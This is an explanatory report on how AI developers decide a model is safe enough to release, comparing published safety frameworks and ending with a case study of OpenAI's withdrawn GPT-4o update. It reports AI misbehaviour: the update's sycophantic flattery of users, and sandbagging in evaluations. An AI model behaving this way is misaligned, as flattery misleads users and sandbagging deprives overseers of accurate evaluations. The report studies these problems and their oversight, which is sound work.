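# How AI companies decide a model is safe enough to release, and where engineers, evaluators and policy teams hold different standards

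## How a company decides that a model is safe enough to release

Before an AI company releases a new model to the public, its staff test whether the model could cause very serious damage, or help someone do so, and whether its safeguards would hold. The largest companies do this under a published policy called a *safety framework*. The framework describes levels of ability, called *capability thresholds*, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon.

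Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its own Preparedness Framework and published the second version in April 2025. Several other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, and a promise to test in ways that do not underestimate the model's abilities. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since drawn on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that draw on them.

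OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies handle lesser harms, such as bad medical advice, through other rules. No test can show that the chance of severe harm is zero, and the companies do not claim that one can, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the summary OpenAI published with the new version, an internal group must tell the company's leaders whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

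### One release, step by step

A company usually publishes a *system card* with a new model, reporting its tests and the release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, explains the steps in its release decision unusually clearly.

Staff tested snapshots of the model taken at various points during training. These included "helpful-only" versions, which lacked the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or independent work. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the scores achieved by any snapshot in its final capabilities assessment. The evidence included automated tests, uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, and red-teaming, in which outside experts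 try to get dangerous help from the model.

Staff also tested the safeguards. They sent the model harmful requests, both in single messages and over long conversations, and checked whether an attacker could hijack it by planting instructions in material it reads while working. These results are separate from the capability results, because a model may know a great deal about pathogens and still be hard to misuse if its safeguards work.

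Anthropic's specialist teams for biology and cybersecurity, together with a new team named Takeoff Intel, then wrote a report on what the model could do. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised it. Both the report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. After more evidence came in and Anthropic consulted outside experts, Takeoff Intel issued a final version, and the stress-testing team commented again. The officer and the chief executive then made the decision, in which the stress-testing team had no vote. They concluded that the model had not reached the next thresholds for weapons or for automating AI research (a *rule-out*), and released it under a set of protections that Anthropic calls the AI Safety Level 3 Standard.

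Anthropic rewrote its policy later the same month. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a *risk report* the main document, in place of a report on one model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, arguing how large the risks from all its current models are, given their safeguards. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable. The internal process is much the same: subject experts draft, colleagues look for weak points, outsiders usually comment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument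 that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway.

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Staff set "indicative thresholds" for these tests beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for slower, deeper work such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming.

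If the model is over a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff describe each way the harm could occur, the protections against it, how well those protections performed, and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can reject it. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse decisions.

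OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group to one-year terms, so the advisers depend for their positions on the people they advise. OpenAI has no named counterpart to Anthropic's stress-testing team. Instead, the advisory group does the questioning and may seek independent opinions.

Some safety decisions now come before release. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI declared for the first time that one of its models had reached Critical, in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would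 be a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI is also preparing a new version of the framework that sets its thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What engineers, evaluators and policy staff each see

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its division of labour. A preparedness team identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities. Safety and alignment researchers worked on making models robust and reliable. Platform safety teams wrote the rules for users, monitored how people used the models, acted against abuse, and passed what they learned back to the researchers. In terms of job roles, the preparedness team were evaluators, the researchers did much of the safeguard engineering, and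 the platform teams did much of the policy work. Other policy staff interpret the framework and deal with governments.

We have to infer what each group knows about a model from its work. Evaluators test the model with its refusals switched off and the best available tools attached, so they see the most it can do. Engineers who build safeguards know which ones are brittle, how often they block harmless customers, and how quickly they could be repaired. Policy staff see the abuse reports, the company's written promises, and how a regulator might interpret those promises. These groups probably don't all have the same idea of "safe enough", but public evidence seldom separates views by job, so we can't assume that engineers as a group are laxer or stricter than evaluators.

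Companies also change how they divide this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Both accounts describe work divided by subject, and Constantin worried that no single team now has an overall view. If so, the head of safety and the advisory group have to put that view together. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that evaluators from four outside organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

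### Private theories

Everyone in these processes works from the same published text, but each person has their own view, often unstated, of what the text means, what evidence would meet its requirements and how much risk is acceptable. This report calls such a view a *private theory*.

*Theory in Practice* (1974), by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, distinguishes a person's espoused theory, which is how they say they would act, from their theory-in-use, which an observer has to infer from what they do. The two often differ, and people are often unaware of it. Suppose an evaluator sincerely believes that a company should release a model only after showing that its safeguards work, but has approved the last three releases with some safeguard tests unfinished because nothing alarming had turned up. The evaluator's espoused theory is "release when shown safe", but their theory-in-use is closer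 to "release unless shown dangerous".

A private theory is slightly broader than a theory-in-use because it includes views people hold consciously but never mention. It also includes beliefs about how the harm would happen, and research on risk communication is a better guide to these. In *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002), Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and colleagues describe a method for studying such beliefs. Researchers first draw a diagram of how specialists think a hazard works, then hold open-ended interviews with other people and compare their answers with the diagram. Some people turned out to believe that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, contaminates a house permanently. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, however well they know the official advice.

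The method only partly applies to AI companies, because the specialists there also disagree, often about hazards nobody has yet observed. Radon researchers could treat the specialists' diagram as roughly correct and measure everyone else against it.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A simple rule from decision theory helps to show where two private theories can part. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *p* the probability that release brings the harm about. Releasing has an expected value of *B* − *pL*. If not releasing counts as zero, release is worthwhile when *pL* is smaller than *B*, that is, when

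*p* < *B*/*L*.

The ratio *B*/*L* is the person's *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of the harm they would accept in return for the benefits. Here are three imaginary colleagues as examples.

| | Estimated probability of harm (*p*) | Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Risk tolerance (*B*/*L*) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.1% | 500 | 0.2% | Release |
| Beth | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.02% | Hold |
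| Chen | 0.01% | 500 | 0.2% | Release |

Amir and Beth agree exactly about the danger, but they disagree about whether to release the model because their risk tolerances differ. Beth thinks the possible loss is ten times worse than Amir does, relative to what the company and its users stand to gain. More testing will not resolve this, because they already agree about the tests.

Amir and Chen estimate the risk differently. Amir puts it at 0.1% and Chen at 0.01%, but both figures are within their tolerances, so they both vote to release the model and nobody in the meeting would notice the difference. Suppose the next model is more capable and each of them triples the estimate. Amir's rises to 0.3%, above his tolerance, and Chen's to 0.03%, still well below. Their votes will now differ, and the disagreement will seem new even though their estimates were already tenfold apart.

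People often mean different things by *p*, though the rule assumes they mean the same thing. Suppose that models already on the market put the yearly chance of some disaster at 1.0%, and that a new release would raise it to 1.1%. One person might give the risk as 1.1%, and another as 0.1%, the amount the release adds. If both share Amir's tolerance of 0.2%, the first would hold the model and the second would release it. The rule as written uses the second figure, because *p* is the harm that release brings about, but the first person hasn't miscalculated if they think a company should answer for the absolute level of danger. People can also disagree about which harm *p* refers to, or whether to judge the model alone or with the best tools a user might attach to it.

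People can also disagree about what a threshold means, and Anthropic has documented a case in its own policy. The February 2026 version set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out places where the policy's wording could be clearer, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public changelog that this phrase could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress, so two employees could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

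The remaining mismatch concerns the *burden of proof*, meaning which side must produce evidence and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Suppose that, after testing, Amir and a colleague both estimate the risk at somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, and both would tolerate 0.2%. Amir would release the model unless someone shows that the risk is above 0.2%, while his colleague would hold it until someone shows that the risk is below 0.2%. They could try averaging over the range. If they give the two ends equal weight, the average is about 0.5% and they should hold; if they give the upper end a weight of one in a hundred, it is about 0.02% and they should release. Averaging therefore helps only if they can agree on the weights, which the test results don't determine.

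When evidence is unclear, a company can use *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model as past a threshold because the company cannot show that it is not. *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg notice from December 2025 (Coulton, 2025), reported that OpenAI was doing something close to this by planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and strengthening its protections accordingly. This approach goes further than OpenAI's general promise to start preparing safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic took a middle course with Opus 4.6. It ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but still prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective assessment.

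Taking precautions lets a company act without first settling whether the model has a dangerous ability. But stronger safeguards take money and time and get in the way of some legitimate users. Outsiders can also no longer tell from the label alone whether the model has the ability or the company was merely unsure. And people can disagree just as much about whether the safeguards are good enough.

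The *B*/*L* rule is a simplification, and neither company's framework prescribes it. It covers only the choice between releasing a model and not releasing it, but a company can usually also wait a month, limit access or add a safeguard, each of which changes both *p* and *B*. The benefits and losses also fall on different people, so an employee who counts mainly the company's gains and losses will get a different ratio from one who counts everybody's. Still, Anthropic now requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which requires a judgement of this form even if nobody assigns numbers.

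### Explicit criteria and testable ones

Writing the standard down does less than one would hope to replace people's private theories of what is safe enough. Many criteria are *explicit*, meaning written down, but not *testable*. A criterion is testable if two competent people, working separately from the same evidence, would apply it the same way.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but two reviewers could accept that standard and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model. They could also disagree about how to apply version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was in force when Opus 4.6 came out and let a model keep its existing protections if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In its current policy, Anthropic asks developers for strong arguments that a system is safe instead of fixing every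 test in advance, and acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Test scores can reduce disagreement, because two people can easily agree on whether a model got 80% on an exam. At OpenAI, though, a score over the indicative threshold is not decisive. The advisory group still makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including whether the tests were any good, so the outcome depends on a judgment that can't itself be tested.

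Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 illustrates OpenAI's reason for this. Anthropic had set scores beforehand on AI research tests, below which it could easily rule out that a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, but Anthropic still concluded that it could not do the job. The company relied on staff members' impressions and a staff survey because the tests covered short tasks, while the job consists largely of long ones. It described such assessments as "more subjective than we would like". Deciding by the scores alone would have been easy but, if the staff were right, would have given the wrong answer.

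Even rules that look mechanical can leave room for argument. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval set by its policy. It lengthened the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it, which had been ambiguous.

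## What published safety frameworks fix in advance and what they leave to judgement

Published frameworks are much firmer about who decides whether to release a model than about how safe it has to be. A framework could settle most of a release decision before anyone tests the model, by fixing the tests, the passing scores, the safeguards each score requires and the person who makes the final decision.

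The December 2025 version of METR's comparison covers the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way to revise the framework. Nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. METR recorded only whether each part was present, so a loose promise to halt a release counts the same as a firm one.

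*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded the same twelve companies on how much they had promised. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. They scored a framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% meant it never mentioned the practice and 100% meant it was exemplary. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it.

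| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

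Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The last column shows the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies for each criterion.

Stelling and colleagues object mainly to "vague commitments that make it difficult to predict company decisions". A reader can usually find out who will decide whether to release a model, but not what standard they will apply. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored below 10%. None stated a tolerance that combined the size of a harm with its probability, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards on a released model, such as a limit on how often attackers may get past its refusals.

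The authors add that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices, and that they deliberately chose a demanding yardstick. There are other reasons to treat the scores as rough. Three of the six authors also co-wrote the paper that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its framework. The scores also cover only documents, and companies' practice can be better or worse. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which it would normally report them.

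Some of the scored documents are also out of date. The study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer promises to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has replaced the Meta document in the study. OpenAI still used version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, to classify its Astra model at the start of September 2026. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

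### Thresholds that sound alike

METR also compared the companies' wording. Most of them ask whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning help beyond what the novice could have got from tools available in 2021. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind measured "uplift in reference scenarios" against a baseline without generative AI. In the first version of its framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

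A new model might give a novice a great deal of help, but no more than any of three chatbots already on the market. It would cross OpenAI's threshold, which uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. It could not have reached Meta's top threshold, which required a model to uniquely enable an outcome, because the novice could have used another chatbot. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still classify the model differently because their employers had chosen different baselines. This is a difference between companies and isn't evidence of how engineers or policy staff differ as groups.

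Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had "sharpened" the definitions in version 3.0 of its framework to pick out the most critical threats, but Stelling and colleagues, who graded the framework, marked version 3.0 down for its definitions. Version 2.0 had described a dangerous acceleration of AI research as, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, while version 3.0 compared it only with "historical rates". The new definitions may well be better targeted, but they are harder for an evaluator to measure against.

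### Three clauses on safeguards

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Before release, OpenAI's framework requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". Meta may release a High-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk "to that of a moderate or lower model".

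| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition observable? | Test results are; "sufficiently" is not | Test results are; "acceptable" is not | Parts of the scenarios are; "substantially contribute" is not |
| Who judges it? | The Safety Advisory Group | The company; the clause names no job or team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Is there a number? | For the size of a severe harm, not its probability | None in the clause | In some scenarios, not for the model's contribution |
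| What follows? | Release, more testing, or stronger safeguards | Release, if security is also adequate | Release, more testing, or stronger safeguards |
| Who can waive it? | Leadership can overrule the group and accept the remaining risk; the board can reverse that | The company can judge a lower level of security adequate | The clause has no waiver, but the officers who classify a model can also approve it |

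Google DeepMind's rule is close to circular, because a model's risk is acceptable if the company assesses that safeguards have made it acceptable. The useful content is the list of factors to consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how common and severe related incidents have been. The factors are not weighted, and the company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

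Google DeepMind is more specific about security, meaning protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It recommends a security level for each threshold. In version 3.1 it raised the level for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But the company may depart from the recommended level if it judges that its existing security is adequate or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The text can therefore support both an engineer who treats the recommended level as a minimum and a manager who treats it as open to adjustment.

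Meta gives evaluators more detail. In one of its scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more, on average, to find. Evaluators could build a test for that, but they would still have to decide whether the model did it for "significantly less cost and/or time", and whether it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe.

Meta's framework uses "substantially contribute" both to define High risk and to set the target for safeguards, since a "moderate or lower" model is one that could not substantially contribute. A reviewer who sets a high bar for "substantially" would therefore rate fewer models High and ask less of the safeguards on those models. Meta has no fixed set of tests to narrow such differences between reviewers.

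Meta's revision also made the framework stricter in one respect, because "substantially contribute" covers more models than "uniquely enable", which is now only one of two routes to the top band, Critical. But the revision loosened Meta's promise to stop developing a Critical model whose risks it could not reduce. The new table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The stricter text below the table requires the company to reduce those risks to the moderate band, so an employee could cite either standard.

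### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI said that version 2 strengthened the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. This is partly true. For every safeguard, staff must choose a measure of how well it works and set an "efficacy threshold". The framework also lists the kinds of claim they can make: that the model will refuse dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring will catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for describing what safeguards against misuse should achieve, the highest mark of the twelve. But staff set the efficacy thresholds for each release, so nobody can look them up beforehand.

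*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of version 2, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it criticizes the safeguards sections for generally not specifying a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

A level of assurance is how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. Suppose that testers try 30 times to get past a model's refusals and fail every time. Even if their attempts fairly represent what real attackers would try, the upper limit on the true success rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is almost 10%. After 300 straight failures, it falls to about 1%. One reviewer might be satisfied with 30 attempts and another might want 300. Both would be following the framework, under which the advisory group recommends release when it is "confident" in the safeguards.

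The phrase also leaves open how small the remaining risk must be. Suppose the advisory group agrees that a model without safeguards would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe attack, and that safeguards cut this to 0.05 points. Three imaginary members might reason as follows:

- Dana concentrates on "minimize". Another month of work would halve the figure, so she would hold the model.
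- Emil concentrates on "sufficiently". He would tolerate 0.1 points, so he would release it.
- Farah compares the model with a rival's product that she thinks already adds 0.5 points. She would release it too.

If the figure were 0.3 points, Emil would change his mind and Farah would not.

Each of them can cite OpenAI's text. Dana can cite the word itself, and Farah can cite an instruction to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Emil and Farah can both cite the passage saying the group is meant to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an argument like this one might at least leave a record inside the company. Even if the three agreed, leadership could apply a different tolerance for risk.

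### When a rival releases without comparable safeguards

OpenAI's framework also has a clause that reflects Farah's way of thinking. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it can "rigorously confirm" what happened. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has made an announcement, but most of the framework is harder for them to check.

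Google DeepMind compares its model with other public models as part of its ordinary release decision. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk its own release adds "is likely low". The clause doesn't require an announcement. One way to satisfy the security requirement is to "match or exceed" the protection of similar models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but required it to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act if it did so. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar effect without mentioning rivals, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another model already makes possible.

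A reasonable argument for such clauses is that withholding a model protects almost nobody if a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, notes that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Companies that measure themselves against one another could all lower their standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and three careful companies are at 8 when a careless one releases a comparable model at 2. If the careful companies only have to match it, they can all drop to 2. If they have to stay more protective, as OpenAI does, they might settle at 3, which would stop the decline but still leave the least careful company setting the standard for everyone.

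OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it depends on the word "meaningfully". In the earlier example, a release raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1.0% to 1.1%. Ten companies could each decide that such an increase was not meaningful and together raise the chance to 2.0%. The total would be lower if the models were close substitutes, since an attacker needs only one, but no company can work that out from its own release alone.

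### Is the room for judgement justified?

The companies have good reasons for not fixing everything in advance. Threats change, and Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which protections a future model will need, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one, which is largely why Anthropic had to rely on its staff's impressions of Opus 4.6. OpenAI called for safety cases but acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

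These are strong reasons to leave the choice of tests and safeguards open, but weaker reasons to leave the goal open. A company need not change how much risk of a mass-casualty attack it accepts when a test becomes outdated or attackers find a new method. Meta gives a related reason for building its framework around catastrophic outcomes, which it calls "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any one model. A company could state how much risk of each outcome it would accept, or at least how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and still revise its tests every month. It is harder to decide whether the limit should be a number, because nobody can yet estimate such small probabilities reliably.

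A company can also settle the burden of proof without using a number. OpenAI comes close to doing this for *sandbagging*, where a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. It suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Evaluators who disagreed about whether a model was sandbagging would at least know to choose the more cautious assumption.

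The study's scores give a rough idea of how much vagueness is unavoidable. Some companies are precise where they can copy an established practice. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, and Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The best score for protecting models from theft is 74%, but the best for safeguards against misuse, where there is less to copy, is only 40%, so inexperience explains part of the vagueness. It explains little of the vagueness about governance, where the median score is 20% but a company could reach 75% by copying the others' best provisions. Still, Stelling and colleagues point out that companies outside the leading five wrote the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria, and that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

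Precise promises also create legal exposure. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They are right about the purpose, but the fines also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "sufficient" safeguards than a promise of a 1% failure rate. The EU's Code of Practice counters this incentive by requiring its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

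In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules with a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document has its own sections on risk tiers and on deciding which risks are acceptable, so staff now have to reconcile the two documents.

Flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they tracked in its framework.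 When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it explained why at length, so people who disagreed could at least challenge its reasoning.

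## GPT-4o in April 2025: good test results and testers' unease

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the launch that something was off. Sycophancy falls well short of the "severe harm" that the company's Preparedness Framework covers, so OpenAI decided whether to release the update through its ordinary launch review. It later explained what each kind of evidence had shown and why it launched anyway, which companies seldom do.

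### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints started almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, mentions a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

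OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the expert testers. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is much more detailed and covers the launch decision.

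### What changed in training

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response. The signals measure whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

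An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

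People who had worked on GPT-4o said colleagues had warned earlier that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Engineers kept relying on the signals because users liked the results.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update, and the winning one was known inside the company as HH. The table combines OpenAI's account of its review with what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about HH.

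| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared test sets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test (a trial comparing versions on a small share of live users) | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were likelier to return daily |
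| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly "off" |

OpenAI calls the expert testing "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well do it to catch what the automated tests and live trials miss. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check on HH. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH's responses did too much to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language.

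The two accounts differ on whether the testers named the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed it there but never wrote it into the test results. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time. If the employees are right, managers had a more specific warning than the word "off" suggests.

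### Why OpenAI went with the numbers

OpenAI says it had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers" alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers could not point to a failing score because no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already said, as Fortune pointed out, that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, but a sycophantic model can also harm users who have no bad intent. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one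 in 2022. OpenAI was already working on its own, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The good results were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If people tend to reward flattery in the moment, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a trial based on those ratings, and enlarging the trial would only make the misleading result more precise. The vibe check was the only evidence in the table that came from people looking for faults in the model's manner, so it deserved more weight than just one negative result among four.

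Commercial goals, like the trial results, favored the update. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. The team responsible for the model's tone was uneasy about a version that did well on the product team's measures, so this is one of the few cases in which public evidence shows that views differed by role. That evidence doesn't show what individual engineers or product managers thought, or who argued for what when the company decided.

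### A standard missing from the launch criteria

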